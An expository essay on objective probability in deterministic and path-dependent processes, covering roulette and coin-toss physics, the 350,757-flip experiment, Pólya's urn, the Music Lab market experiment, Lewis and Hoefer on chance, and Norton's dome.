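1. Each starting speed leads to one sector, and a slightly higher speed leads to the next. The possible speeds therefore form narrow bands that lead alternately to red and black.
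2. In any stretch of speeds that contains many bands, red and black take up about equal shares. The philosopher Michael Strevens calls this property microconstancy.
3. The starting speed varies from spin to spin. A curve, called a density, represents how probable the different speeds are, and it rises and falls gradually enough for neighbouring bands to have nearly the same probability.
4. Pairing each red band with a black neighbour and adding up the pairs gives red a probability of about one half.

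The function is "arbitrary" because any curve that satisfies the third step will work. A strong croupier and a weak one have quite different curves, but both get red about half the time. De Canson notes that the second and third steps also compensate for each other, so the narrower the bands, the bumpier the curve can be.

Poincaré showed that if the density is kept fixed while the sectors become ever narrower, the probability of red approaches one half. Rosenthal objects that real roulette wheels have compartments of a fixed width, so it isn't clear how this limit applies to them. For a density with a single peak, however, a short argument bounds the probability of red for sectors of any fixed width.

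### How close to one half

We measure the total angle of a spin in turns. Let w be the width of each band and M the peak height of the density. A band's probability is the area under the density across that band, so it can't be greater than wM.

With a single peak, the probabilities of successive bands rise to a largest value and then fall. Suppose the largest belongs to a red band, and call it a₀. Call the bands to its right a₁, a₂ and so on, and those to its left b₁, b₂ and so on. The difference between the two colours is then

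Pr(red) − Pr(black) = (a₀ − a₁ + a₂ − …) − (b₁ − b₂ + b₃ − …).

The terms in each bracket shrink and alternate in sign, so the first bracket lies between 0 and a₀ and the second between 0 and b₁. The whole difference therefore lies between −b₁ and a₀, and neither of these is larger than wM in size. If the largest band is black, the same argument works with the colours exchanged. Since red and black add up to 1, the distance of red from one half is only half the difference between them. So the probability of red is certainly within wM of one half, and in fact within half of that:

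|Pr(red) − 1/2| ≤ wM/2 ≤ wM.

Suppose the total angle has a bell-shaped spread with a standard deviation of one turn, which means that about two thirds of spins end within a turn of the average. The peak of that curve has a height of about 0.4. With bands of 1/36 turn, wM is about 0.011, so the probability of red lies between 48.9% and 51.1%. It makes no difference whether the average spin is eight turns or fifteen. (A perfect bell curve comes far closer to one half than this, because the errors on the two sides of its peak almost exactly cancel. The bound also has to cover lopsided curves of the same height.)

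Now suppose the casino pays by the total number of turns instead. Red wins up to five turns, black from five to ten, red from ten to fifteen, and so on. With bands five turns wide, wM is about 2. A probability can't be more than 0.5 away from one half, so the bound rules nothing out.

The probability of red now depends on who spins the wheel. With the same spread of one turn, a croupier who averages 12.5 turns gets red about 98.8% of the time, and one who averages 17.5 turns gets it about 1.2% of the time. A tiny difference in speed can still change the outcome of a spin that ends very close to fifteen turns. But the boundaries where this happens are few and widely spaced, so they don't mix the outcomes, and the croupier's habits determine the probability almost completely.

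### The physics of a coin toss

A tossed coin is sensitive in the same way. In 1986 the mathematician Joseph Keller analysed an idealised coin that has no thickness, spins end over end without air resistance and lands without bouncing. If it leaves the hand heads up with upward speed u and spin ω, it stays in the air for a time 2u/g, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, and turns through an angle of 2ωu/g. It lands heads if that angle is within a quarter turn of a whole number of turns. On a chart of spin against upward speed, the heads and tails regions form alternating curved bands, which are narrower for more vigorous tosses. A coin that never turns over lands the way it started. Mahadevan and Yong (2011) explain in *Probability, physics, and the coin toss* that Keller's coin becomes exactly fair only in the limit of infinite speed and spin.

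The spread of inputs comes from the person tossing the coin. The statistician Persi Diaconis had engineers at Harvard build a mechanical coin flipper. According to Texas Public Radio's *The Not So Random Coin Toss* (2004), a coin that the machine launches in exactly the same way lands the same way. Such a machine could produce heads every time, according to the Mathematical Association of America's site (MAA 2009). The bands are as narrow as before, so the coin is still as sensitive to its launch, but every toss falls in the same band.

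Diaconis, Susan Holmes and Richard Montgomery then studied tosses more like those of real people in *Dynamical Bias in the Coin Toss* (2007). A real coin wobbles as well as turning end over end. An imaginary arrow standing straight out of the face that starts on top shows why the wobble matters. In Keller's toss, the arrow swings from up to down and back, spending equal time in each half of its circle. In a wobbling toss, it circles around a different axis, the direction of the coin's angular momentum, which stays fixed while the coin is in the air. Bayesian Spectacles' *Why a Flipped Coin Favors the Side It Started On* (2026) explains that this circle usually lies more on the starting side. The face that started on top therefore spends more than half the flight on top, and is slightly more likely to be on top when somebody catches the coin.

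Diaconis and his colleagues estimated from measurements of real tosses that a coin lands on its starting side about 51% of the time. *Dynamics and Probability in the Toss of a Coin* (2023) cites the more exact figure of 50.83%. Tossing harder narrows the bands but doesn't remove the bias, because the bands that lead back to the starting side still take up more than half of the space. Fine mixing can therefore make a probability stable at a value other than one half. Symmetry alone would suggest one half, and only the physics of the wobble explains the difference.

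### 350,757 flips

Bartoš, Sarafoglou and colleagues tested the prediction by hand in *Fair coins tend to land on the same side they started* (2023). Forty-eight people filmed themselves flipping 44 kinds of coin in sequences of about 100. They caught each coin, wrote down which side was up, and started the next flip from that side. In 178,079 of 350,757 flips, the coin landed on the side it had started from, a rate of 50.8% with a 95% interval from 50.6% to 50.9%.

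Heads came up 175,421 times, or 50.0%. The two results are compatible. If p is the probability of landing on the starting side, and the coin is equally likely to start heads up or tails up, then

Pr(heads) = (1/2)p + (1/2)(1 − p) = 1/2,

whatever the value of p. Anyone who hides the starting side, or chooses it at random, gets a fair toss from a biased process.

The same-side rate varied much more from person to person than the rate of heads did. Individual rates ran from 48.7% to 60.1%, a spread too wide for chance alone to explain, although the four highest rates came from people who had each made fewer than 4,000 flips. Without those four, the overall rate was 50.6%. The bias also declined as people made more flips. The rate for a person's first flips was 51.5% in a model of this decline, and Bartoš and colleagues suggest that 10,000 flips, about ten hours' work, might be enough to virtually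 eliminate the bias. They can't rule out that tiredness or waning attention, rather than practice, caused the decline. The flippers knew what the experiment was testing, so some could in principle have steered their results, but the close match with a prediction from physics makes this unlikely.

So even a coin has several probabilities. If the starting side is random, the probability of heads is the same for all 48 people. The probability of landing on the starting side depends on who tosses the coin and how much practice they have had, so it is neither unique nor constant unless those details are specified. The overall figure also depends on the weighting. Pooling all the flips gives 50.8%, while a model that allows each person a separate rate gives 51.0%.

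Von Kries distrusted medical and social statistics for a similar reason. They average over people who differ in ways that affect the outcome. Rosenthal compares such statistics to six urns with different mixtures of balls. If a die chooses the urn, drawing a white ball has a definite probability for the whole procedure and another for each urn. If nobody can say what corresponds to the die, it is doubtful whether the average is an objective probability of anything.

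### Where the input probabilities come from

The main objection to using the method as an account of objective probability is that it starts with a density over speeds, which is already a set of probabilities. De Canson points out that the method is a mathematical theorem and that somebody has to decide what the density represents. If it represents how often various speeds occur, the theorem gives the frequency of red. If it represents someone's beliefs about the speed, the theorem gives what that person should believe about the colour. A critic who denies that starting speeds have objective probabilities can therefore accept the whole derivation above and still deny that red has an objective probability.

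Strevens replies by appealing to actual frequencies. The speeds of the many spins in a casino form a scattered pattern that a smooth curve fits well, so the input consists of facts about the world. Hoefer, whose account also starts from actual events, likewise holds that gambling devices have objective chances whether or not the world is deterministic. But replacing a finite list of speeds with a curve is an idealisation. Rosenthal adds that frequencies can arise by coincidence, and that a true probability should also hold for spins that nobody made. On the frequency reading, the probability also belongs mainly to a type of spin, and only indirectly to the next spin.

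Rosenthal tries to do without input probabilities. *The Natural-Range Conception of Probability* (2009) proposes defining the probability of red as the proportion of possible starting states that lead to red, provided that the proportion is about the same in every region of states that isn't too small. The wheel meets this condition, and the definition doesn't refer to beliefs or frequencies. Rosenthal's *Probabilities as Ratios of Ranges in Initial-State Spaces* presents this definition as an alternative to both frequencies and propensities in a deterministic world.

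Counting states this way requires care about which states the process can reach. Mahadevan and Yong discuss how thick a coin must be to land on its edge a third of the time. The mathematician John von Neumann is said to have answered that the thickness should be 0.354 of the diameter, presumably by treating every orientation in space as equally likely. But a coin spinning end over end passes through only a circle of orientations, so the correct ratio for it is 1/√3, or about 0.577. Mahadevan and Yong's experiments with thick coins supported this ratio.

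A harder problem for Rosenthal is why a proportion of states should guide anyone's beliefs. If the speeds in some casino kept falling in the red bands, a gambler who went on treating red as a 50% bet would lose money. Rosenthal concedes in his 2016 paper that the structure of the possible states cannot by itself make a probability claim true. His remedy, taken from von Kries, is to look further back in time for whatever produced the odd inputs.

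A carnival wheel illustrates the remedy. It has a pin at each boundary between sectors and slows down mainly because the pins hit a fixed pointer. If each black sector is twice as wide as each red one, red covers a third of the rim but wins considerably more than a third of the time. The final positions don't have a smooth density, because the pins make it rise and fall in step with the sectors. The starting speeds usually do have one, and the proportion of speeds that lead to red gives the right probability for red. If a strange pattern has no explanation in the starting conditions, von Kries would call it a coincidence that leaves the probability unchanged. This approach is sensible for carnival wheels, but it still assumes smoothness at an earlier stage.

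Wayne Myrvold takes the density to be a reasonable person's credences about the starting speed and asks how the physics of the wheel turns them into credences about the outcome. Suppose one gambler expects spins of ten turns, give or take one, and another expects fourteen, give or take two. If both have bell-shaped credences, they disagree strongly about the speed, but the bound implies that their credences in red differ by less than one percentage point. De Canson quotes Myrvold's claim that the dynamics "lead all reasonable credences" to one half. Myrvold calls the result an epistemic chance. In *Beyond Chance and Credence* (2021), he presents it as part of a wider case that the usual division between objective chance and degree of belief is inadequate for probability in physics. Gallow, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Deterministic Chance*, also builds chances for deterministic systems out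 of reasonable initial credences.

The weak point in this answer is the word "reasonable". A gambler could be certain, for no good reason, that the speed lies in one particular red band. Given the wheel's dynamics, he would then be certain of red, and only a standard of good reasoning rules this out. De Canson makes a related criticism, arguing that the requirement to have a particular credence in red comes from a general norm against having two different credences in the same state of affairs under two descriptions, and that the dynamics add nothing to that norm. She has a point about where the requirement comes from, but the dynamics still explain why people who start with different beliefs end up agreeing about red. She also says that her view is compatible with the probabilities being objective.

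For roulette, the choice between these accounts makes almost no practical difference, because actual frequencies, proportions of states and reasonable credences all give red a probability close to one half. The accounts give different results when the bands are five turns wide. A croupier's past spins may still yield a frequency. Rosenthal's definition gives no probability, because the proportion of red varies between regions of speeds. If one of Myrvold's two gamblers expected 12.5 turns and the other 17.5, each with a spread of one turn, their credences in red would be about 99% and 1%, and the dynamics would not bring them closer.

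### When sensitivity helps

Sensitivity to small causes supports a stable probability when the process mixes the outcomes finely and evenly and the inputs are spread smoothly. Fine mixing requires many boundaries between outcomes within the range of likely inputs. The two-well bowl has only one boundary, so a marble's sensitivity near the ridge does not make the probability stable.

Mixing can also be fine but uneven. Suppose red bands take up half of every small region below ten turns and three quarters of every small region above it. If 30% of spins exceed ten turns, the probability of red is (0.7 × 0.5) + (0.3 × 0.75), or 57.5%. If 70% do, it is 67.5%. Narrower bands would not remove this difference, because the probability would still depend on the share of fast spins, which the mixing does not determine.

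The smooth spread can fail even when the mixing is perfect. The coin-tossing machine has hardly any spread, so it can repeat one result indefinitely. A croupier skilled enough to aim for the red bands would have a density with a spike on each of them, and would get red nearly every time on a wheel where everyone else gets it half the time. There may still be a well-defined probability of red for this croupier, perhaps 95%, but it comes from the croupier's skill. If there were no objective probabilities for what the croupier does, the wheel's sensitivity could not supply them.

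## Pólya's urn and the music download experiment

In many historical processes, unlike spins of a roulette wheel, earlier events change the odds of later ones. In Lenski's flasks, for example, citrate use became more likely after certain earlier mutations. When the past keeps changing the odds, people may doubt that the outcome ever had an objective probability. We can test that doubt on an urn whose contents depend on earlier draws, because we can calculate all of its probabilities.

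George Pólya and Florian Eggenberger described the urn in the 1920s. The simplest version starts with one red ball and one black ball. Someone draws a ball at random, returns it to the urn with another ball of the same colour, and draws again. Every red draw therefore makes further red draws more likely.

### The same draw, two correct probabilities

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two red balls and one black, so the next draw is red with probability 2/3. If it is black, that probability is 1/3. Before anyone has drawn a ball, the chance of red on the second draw is therefore

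(1/2 × 2/3) + (1/2 × 1/3) = 1/2.

The same is true of every later draw. Suppose the urn holds t balls, of which r are red. A red draw raises the share of red to (r + 1)/(t + 1), and a black draw lowers it to r/(t + 1). Weighted by their probabilities, these two shares average out to

(r/t) × (r + 1)/(t + 1) + (1 − r/t) × r/(t + 1) = r/t,

which is the share before the draw. Mathematicians call a process with this property a martingale. Since the share starts at one half, its expected value stays at one half, and the chance of red on the thousandth draw is 1/2.

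If the first draw is red, the chance of red on the thousandth draw rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Both figures are correct, the first given an urn with one ball of each colour and the second given an urn with two red balls and one black.

### Where the share of red settles

Each draw changes the share of red balls less as the urn fills up. Once the urn holds 10,000 balls, a single draw changes the share by less than 0.01 percentage points. *A martingale approach for Pólya urn processes* (2020) proves that the share converges with probability 1, so in practice every run settles down, though at different values. One run might end up near 23% red and another near 71%.

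In n draws, every number of reds from 0 to n is equally likely. The sequence red, red, black has probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The sequence black, red, red has probability 1/2 × 1/3 × 2/4, which is also 1/12. In general, as *A survey of random processes with reinforcement* explains, the probability of a sequence depends only on how many draws of each colour it contains, not on their order. A sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)!/(n + 1)!. There are n!/(k!(n − k)!) such sequences, so the probability of drawing exactly k reds is the product of the two expressions, 1/(n + 1), which doesn't depend on k.

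After ten draws, every total from zero to ten reds has the same probability, 1/11. By contrast, ten tosses of a fair coin give exactly five heads about 25% of the time and ten heads only about once in 1,024 attempts, even though, before the first draw or toss, red on any given draw is as likely as heads on any given toss, at 1/2. As the number of draws grows, the distribution of the share of red approaches a uniform one, so before the first draw the final share is as likely to lie between 0% and 10% as between 45% and 55%.

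So the frequency in one run can be a very poor guide to the chance at the start. Before the first draw, the chance of red is 1/2 for every draw to come. Someone who then watched a million draws, 71% of them red, could wrongly conclude that the chance had been 71% all along. To find the 1/2 by counting, we would have to restart the urn many times and count how often, say, the thousandth draw was red. That is easy with an urn, but we have only one run of human history.

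### After eight red draws and two black

Suppose the first ten draws produce eight reds and two blacks. The urn now holds nine red balls and three black, so the next draw is red with probability 3/4. The chance that red's share eventually settles above one half has risen much further, from 0.5 to about 0.97.

To see why, we can treat the urn as if it started with nine red balls and three black. The final share of red then follows a beta distribution with parameters 9 and 3, which is also the distribution of the ninth smallest of eleven numbers picked at random between 0 and 1. The ninth smallest is above one half whenever no more than eight of the eleven fall below one half. This is as likely as getting no more than eight heads in eleven tosses of a fair coin, which has a probability of 1,981/2,048, or 0.967.

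| Draws so far | Urn now holds | Chance that the next draw is red | Chance that red ends with the majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 red, 1 black | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 red | 2 red, 1 black | 0.67 | 0.75 |
| 3 red, 1 black | 4 red, 2 black | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| 8 red, 2 black | 9 red, 3 black | 0.75 | 0.97 |

The second and third rows have the same share of red but different chances of a final majority, because each draw changes the share less in a fuller urn. For the same reason, early draws have the largest effects. A red first draw from the original urn raises the chance of a red majority from 50% to 75%. In an urn that starts with 100 balls of each colour, a red first draw raises it only to about 53%.

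A mistake about the starting contents has the same effect as an extra draw. Miscounting the small urn by one ball may make the probability wrong by 25 percentage points, but the same mistake hardly matters in an urn of 200 balls. A path-dependent process can therefore have a definite probability that is not robust, especially near its beginning.

### Changing the odds or discovering them

Repeatedly tossing a coin produces exactly the same pattern as drawing from the urn if the coin's chance of heads is first chosen at random between 0 and 1 and kept secret. An observer who sees heads on the first toss should give heads a probability of 2/3 on the second, just as with the urn. *Variations on Reinforced Random Walks* (2023) states the general result that, given the share at which the urn eventually settles, the draws behave like independent draws with that fixed probability.

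The two processes work differently, however. A red draw changes the urn's contents and so raises the chance of red on the next draw. A toss that lands heads doesn't change the coin and only gives the observer evidence about its bias. Nobody could tell from the results of a single run, however long, which process had produced them. So when an event leads people to raise their estimate of an outcome's probability, the event may have made the outcome more likely, or it may have been evidence that the outcome was already more likely than they had thought.

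We can tell the two explanations apart by repeating the run. A second long run of tosses with the same coin will settle at the same share of heads, but if we restart the urn with one ball of each colour, the colours will almost certainly settle at different shares than before.

### One ending or several

Social scientists borrowed the idea behind the urn to explain why an early accident might have lasting effects. In *Path Dependence*, Page (2006) writes that path dependence began as the idea that a small initial advantage or a few random shocks could alter the course of history. He says the term has since expanded to cover almost any process in which someone can find increasing returns, where choosing an option makes it more likely to be chosen again.

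Eric Desjardins gave path dependence a more exact meaning for biology. In his dissertation, *Historicity in biology* (2009), he argues that the most fundamental property of a historical process is its capacity to retain information about its past. Such a process must have more than one possible outcome, and its outcome must causally depend on what came before. He later separated path dependence from dependence on initial conditions, a distinction that Marc Ereshefsky takes up in *Species, Historicity, and Path Dependency* (2014). The urn illustrates this distinction. Every run starts with the same two balls, so only the draws can explain why one run settles at 23% red and another at 71%.

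Desjardins represents path dependence with a branching tree that has a probability on each branch. Suppose a process goes first to B1 or B2, each with probability 0.5. From B1, it goes to outcome S1 with probability 0.9 and to S2 with probability 0.1. From B2, these probabilities are reversed. At the outset, S1 and S2 each have a probability of (0.5 × 0.9) + (0.5 × 0.1) = 0.5. After the first step, the probability of S1 is 0.9 if the process went to B1 and 0.1 if it went to B2.

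Wong contrasts this tree with a weaker kind of path dependence that is common in economics. The economists' definition requires only that earlier steps change the probabilities of later ones. Wong draws a tree in which the first step affects which intermediate state comes next, so the process is path dependent for a while. But the outcome is inevitable because every route leads to it.

A small change to the urn's rule produces this weaker kind. Suppose that after each draw we add two balls of the colour drawn and one of the other colour. A red first draw still makes red more likely on the second, since the urn then holds three red balls and two black. But the share of red now always tends to one half. *Vertex-reinforced random walk on Z visits finitely many states* credits this 1965 result to Freedman. So evidence that early events changed the odds of the next few events doesn't show that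 they changed the odds of the final outcome. We also need to know whether something in the process undoes the effect of early events over time.

Desmond, in *Symmetry breaking and the emergence of path-dependence*, considers trees seriously limited and proposes networks of causes as a more general framework. One drawback appears in the urn, where a tree for ten draws needs 1,024 separate routes although only eleven different mixtures of balls can result. This drawback affects how we describe the process, but the urn's probabilities are the same with or without a tree.

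### Eight histories of one music market

When people can see what others have chosen, early choices may attract later ones, much as drawing a red ball from Pólya's urn makes further red draws more likely. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested this by running several copies of the same market in parallel. Their website, Music Lab, offered 48 songs by unknown bands to 14,341 participants, most of whom came from a site popular with teenagers. Participants could listen to any song, rate it and then download it for free.

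The site randomly assigned a fifth of the participants to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. It divided the rest among eight "worlds", in which people could also see how often earlier participants in their own world had downloaded each song. Every song started with no downloads in every world. The researchers ran two such experiments, each with about 700 people per world. In the first, the songs appeared in a grid, in a random order for each participant. In the second, each of the eight worlds showed the songs in a single list with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more conspicuous.

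Salganik and colleagues measured a song's success by its share of all downloads in its world. They measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when every song has the same share and approaches 1 when one song has all the downloads. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group, so popular songs became more popular and unpopular songs less popular.

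To measure unpredictability, the researchers took the difference between a song's shares in two worlds and averaged it over all 28 possible pairs of worlds, then over all 48 songs. Some difference was bound to appear by luck alone, since each world in the first experiment produced only about 830 downloads, or 17 per song. To account for this, they randomly split the independent group into two halves, each about the size of one world, and compared those, repeating the split 1,000 times. The eight worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did.

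This comparison tests whether a song's success depended partly on earlier choices, as in Pólya's urn, or only on a fixed appeal, like the bias of a coin. If only appeal mattered, the song's share of downloads should have varied between worlds no more than it did between random halves of the independent group. It varied more, and the extra variation must come from what participants saw of earlier choices, since this was the only difference between the two conditions.

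Inequality and unpredictability were also both higher in the second experiment than in the first, which the researchers take as evidence that stronger influence increases both. This comparison is less secure than the one within each experiment because participants were not randomly assigned to the two experiments. Salganik and colleagues report that 36% of participants were female in the first experiment and 74% in the second, but they doubt that the change in recruitment had a substantial effect.

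The researchers measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent group, and better songs still did better on average in the eight worlds. The best songs never did very badly and the worst never did extremely well, but almost any other result was possible. The best songs had the least predictable market shares, because a good song might do moderately well in one world and become a huge hit in another, while songs of middling quality had the least predictable ranks.

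Salganik and colleagues conclude that this unpredictability is inherent in the process, and that knowing more about the songs or the participants would not remove it. That seems right if we describe the starting state as they do, with the same songs, no downloads, and groups that differ only by random assignment. Someone who also knew exactly when each participant would arrive, and in what mood, might predict more. The result is a clear case of contingency per se relative to the researchers' coarser description.

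### What eight worlds can show about a probability

If a song is the most popular in some worlds but not in others, its success was not inevitable from that starting point. Eight worlds are enough to establish this, but far too few to measure how probable its success was. If a song came first in two of them, the estimated probability would be 25%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to 65%. Even a song that never came first might have had a probability as high as 37%. The market's average unpredictability is much better established than any single song's chance of success, because its estimate uses all 48 songs.

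Eight results also can't show by themselves that there is a stable probability to measure, because any eight results yield a fraction, whether or not another eight would yield a similar one. A later experiment provides better evidence. Its 2,930 participants differed considerably from the original group in background and preferences, but the results were similar at the level of the whole market. This suggests that the degree of unpredictability is a property of this kind of market, not just of one group of teenagers in 2004.

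The researchers suspect that experts fail to predict hits because of limits that no amount of skill or information could overcome. Such limits would prevent experts from naming the winner in advance, but not from giving each song a probability of winning. In Pólya's urn, nobody can predict what share of red the urn will settle on, but the probability that red ends with the majority is exactly 50%.

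### Whether the chance changes or the set-up does

In the urn, the chance of a red majority seems to rise from 0.5 to 0.967 over ten draws. Lewis holds that it really does rise, just as the walker's chance in the labyrinth rose and fell. He pictures time as a tree, with a single trunk for the past and many branches for the possible futures. An event's chance at a later time equals its chance at an earlier time, conditional on everything that has happened in between.

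The urn's chances follow this rule. At the start, the chance of eight reds in the first ten draws is 1/11, or 0.0909. The chance that this happens and red also ends with the majority is 0.0879. Dividing the second figure by the first gives 0.967, the probability of a red majority given eight reds in ten draws. The chances at the start therefore already implied the new chance, and the draws determined which conditional probability now applies.

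For Hoefer, 0.5 and 0.967 are the fixed chances of two different set-ups. He argues that Lewis's chance at a given time also belongs to a set-up, which is the entire history of the world up to that time.

The two views differ most over past events. Suppose we know that eight of the ten draws were red, but nobody remembers the colour of the fifth. Lewis would say that the chance that it was red is now either 1 or 0, because the past is no longer a matter of chance. Hoefer would say that the fifth draw, like yesterday's coin toss, keeps its original chance of 1/2. Yet both would tell us to be 80% confident that it was red, because the probability of a sequence doesn't depend on the order of its colours, so each draw is equally likely to be one of the eight reds. Lewis would treat the 80% as our credence that the chance is 1, while Hoefer would say that we should use the information about the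 ten draws instead of the chance of 1/2 because it is a better guide.

Lewis argues that facts about the past are admissible evidence and that, given the fact that a draw was red, our credence that it was red must be 1, so its chance must be 1 as well. Hoefer replies that this fact is inadmissible because it directly tells us the outcome. Eagle (2012), in *Is the Past a Matter of Chance?*, sides with Lewis about the actual world but thinks this exchange can't settle the matter, because nobody understands "admissible" independently of their view of chance. Each philosopher's judgement about admissibility therefore just repeats his judgement about whether the past is chancy.

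Eagle also makes Lewis's view sound less strange by suggesting that "the chance" works like "the prime minister", which refers to different people at different times without any of them having to change. This brings Lewis quite close to Hoefer. Both can accept that the probability of a red majority is 0.5 from the original urn and 0.967 from the urn with nine red balls and three black. They disagree about whether to call this one chance that rose or two chances that stayed the same, but on either view the probability is well defined once someone names the starting point.

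Lewis and Hoefer differ over what can serve as a starting point. Lewis allows it to be the whole world as it stands at noon today, even though that exact state will never recur. Hoefer requires a well-defined chance set-up, such as the urn with two balls. On his view, we must find such a set-up before we can speak of a chance for a process that has run only once, whether or not the process is path dependent.

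## Norton's dome and frequencies that never settle

A roulette wheel, a Pólya urn and a flask of bacteria can each produce more than one outcome, and we can calculate the probabilities of those outcomes or estimate them by counting. Mellor's idea that possibility comes in degrees requires every open outcome to have a probability, even if nobody knows what it is, and Wong's definition of contingency allows no exceptions. In 2003 the philosopher of physics John Norton published a possible exception that uses only Newton's laws of motion.

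### A mass at the top of a dome

Norton, in *The Dome*, a web page about the example, describes a mass at rest exactly at the top of a smooth dome. The mass is a point with no size, and it slides without friction. Let r be its distance from the top, measured along the surface. At distance r, the surface lies 2r^(3/2)/(3g) below the top, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. With this shape, the force along the surface on a mass of one unit is √r, so Newton's second law gives

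r'' = √r,

where r'' is the acceleration away from the top.

There is no force at the top, so the mass can stay there for ever. But for any time T that we care to choose, the equation has another solution, in which the mass stays at the top until T and then moves away according to

r = (t − T)⁴/144.

Differentiating gives a speed of (t − T)³/36 and an acceleration of (t − T)²/12, which equals the square root of r, as the equation requires. Six seconds after T, for example, the mass is 9 units from the top and its acceleration is 3. At T itself the position, speed and acceleration are all zero, so the moving solution joins smoothly onto the resting one. The mass can therefore sit still for a second or a million years and then slide off in any direction, although nothing has disturbed it.

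People naturally ask what sets the mass moving at T. Norton answers that T is the last instant of rest, and that there is no first instant of motion. At any instant after T, the mass has already been moving for some time. Newton's first law still holds, because the mass does not accelerate at any instant when no force acts on it.

The motion seems less strange in reverse. If we push the mass up from the rim, it falls back when the push is too weak and goes over the top when the push is too strong. With exactly the right push, it comes to rest at the top after a finite time and can remain there. Newton's laws also allow the reverse, in which a mass rests at the top and then slides off. The argument fails on a hemisphere, because a mass given exactly the right push would never reach the top.

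Position and velocity fully specify the state of a Newtonian point mass, whereas gene frequencies only partly describe Beatty's two populations. Even so, a single starting state on the dome has many possible futures.

### No probability for the waiting time

The dome looks the same in every direction, so it is natural to treat all directions of departure as equally likely. Norton argues that no similar reasoning assigns probabilities to the waiting time.

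If all waiting times are equally likely, the mass has the same probability p of leaving in each second. If p is greater than zero, however small, adding it up over infinitely many seconds gives an infinite total, but the total can't exceed 1. If p is zero, the total is zero, and the mass has no chance of ever leaving.

One possible solution is to give every finite stretch of time a probability of 0 and the infinite future a probability of 1. The mass is then certain to stay at rest for more than a second, and also for more than a million years. In *The Material Theory of Induction*, Norton objects that we could apply the same treatment to 1/T instead of the waiting time T, which would make the mass certain to move within the first second. The physics gives no reason to prefer T to 1/T.

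Radioactive decay suggests a better approach. An atom's chance of decaying in the next minute does not depend on how long it has already lasted. The situation of the resting mass never changes either, so the same rule seems to suit it. The rule implies that the probability of no departure by time t is

e^(−t/τ),

where τ is the average wait. But somebody has to supply τ. If τ is one millisecond, the mass has a 99.9% chance of leaving within 7 milliseconds. If τ is a thousand years, it has a 99.9% chance of still being there after a year. Physicists can measure the corresponding number for radium, but neither Newton's laws nor the shape of the dome contains a value for the mass.

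Norton slightly overstates the point when he writes that the physics provides no time scale. A dome has a finite size, so the time the mass takes to slide halfway to the rim is a time scale of sorts. But no law connects the length of the slide to the length of the wait, so someone who set τ equal to the sliding time would be adding a rule that isn't in the physics.

### Whether the dome is a fair example

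The dome violates the Lipschitz condition, a smoothness requirement that limits how sharply a force can change from place to place. When the condition holds, a theorem guarantees that each starting state has only one future. The force √r changes at a rate of 1/(2√r), which grows without limit towards the top. Norton designed the dome by starting from a textbook violation of the condition and looking for a physical system that would fit it.

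The philosopher Alexandre Korolev has suggested that Newtonian physics tacitly assumes the condition. Norton (2008) replies in *The Dome* (a journal article with the same main title as the web page) that the condition is sufficient for a unique future but not necessary. For example, if the mass starts at r = 0 with some outward speed, r'' = √r has exactly one solution, even though the condition fails there too. Making the condition a law would therefore rule out some well-behaved motions, while requiring only determinism would leave open which of the dome's many motions is the right one.

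Other critics object to the idealisations. Real surfaces bend under a weight, real objects have a size, and quantum mechanics forbids placing anything exactly at rest at an exact point. Norton agrees that no such dome could exist, but he says the example is about what Newton's theory allows, and that textbooks are full of point masses and frictionless surfaces. The sharp edge of an ideal tabletop is even less smooth than the top of his dome.

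Chen and Kuo (2026), in *Finite Bodies on Norton's Dome*, show that Norton's result depends on the mass being a point. They replace it with a rigid sphere of radius ρ. Near the top of the dome, the sphere's centre moves as if it were on an ordinary round hill, with an acceleration of about gq/ρ, where q is the distance the centre has travelled. This force satisfies the smoothness condition. For a ball with a radius of 1 centimetre, starting at rest ten times closer to the top delays the departure by only about 0.07 seconds. But every further factor of ten adds the same delay, so a sphere at rest at the exact top never leaves, however small it is.

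Norton had already answered a similar objection about domes with slightly blunted tops, on which a point mass also stays put. He pointed out that a limiting case can differ from all the cases that approach it. For example, the forces on the supports of a slightly elastic beam have definite values, while those on a perfectly rigid beam may not. This is a good defence of the dome as a consistent piece of theory, but it does not make the dome relevant to real balls. *Megascopic Quantum Phenomena. A Critical Study of Physical Interpretations* (2020) quotes the philosopher David Malament, who was dissatisfied with both the short verdict that Newtonian mechanics is indeterministic and the short verdict that the dome is not a proper Newtonian system.

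Norton accepts that small changes to the dome remove the indeterminism. He thinks indeterminism is much more common in systems with infinitely many parts, and illustrates this with an endless row of dominoes. Each domino falls because the next one along the row hits it, and the falls take 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a second and so on, so the whole collapse takes one second. The row has no last domino, so there is no first fall, and the collapse can happen without anything to start it. The laws again give no probability for when it happens, but an endless row of dominoes is no more realistic than the dome.

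### Whether disturbances restore a probability

Any real mass would receive tiny knocks from air molecules and passing lorries, and their statistics might determine when it leaves. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers (2020), in *Assigning probabilities to non-Lipschitz mechanical systems*, reduce these knocks to an infinitesimal initial displacement and speed, smaller than any ordinary positive number. They treat all such starts as equally likely and find that in almost all of them the mass slides off without a measurable delay. Leaving at once therefore has probability 1, while waiting for any noticeable time and staying for ever both have probability 0. On a dome with only two directions, left and right each have probability 1/2.

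A bell-shaped distribution of infinitesimal starting states gives the same results, but a lopsided distribution would not. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers say that anyone who knows how the mass was put in place should use that knowledge instead of assuming a uniform distribution. As with the roulette wheel, the probabilities of the starting states need justification. Norton's general answer to such proposals is that they add new physics and so solve a different problem.

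Small disturbances do not always lead to one set of probabilities either. In *Statistical determinism in non-Lipschitz dynamical systems*, Drivas, Mailybaev and Raibekas (2020) add random noise to systems with a similar breakdown of smoothness, then shrink the noise to zero. They prove that the resulting probabilities do not depend on the kind of noise, but only if the system has certain chaotic properties. Vanpoucke and Wenmackers describe earlier work on turbulent flow in which two natural ways of smoothing the equations sometimes gave different probabilities.

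A real ball on a real dome may well have a probability of rolling off within a second. But the undisturbed dome still counts against the general principle that every possible event has a definite probability, because Newton's laws allow the ball to roll off without assigning a probability to it. Defenders of the principle can reply that the dome is not a genuine possibility, or that its chances are extra facts that the laws leave out. Either reply needs an argument, so the mere possibility of an event does not guarantee that it has a probability.

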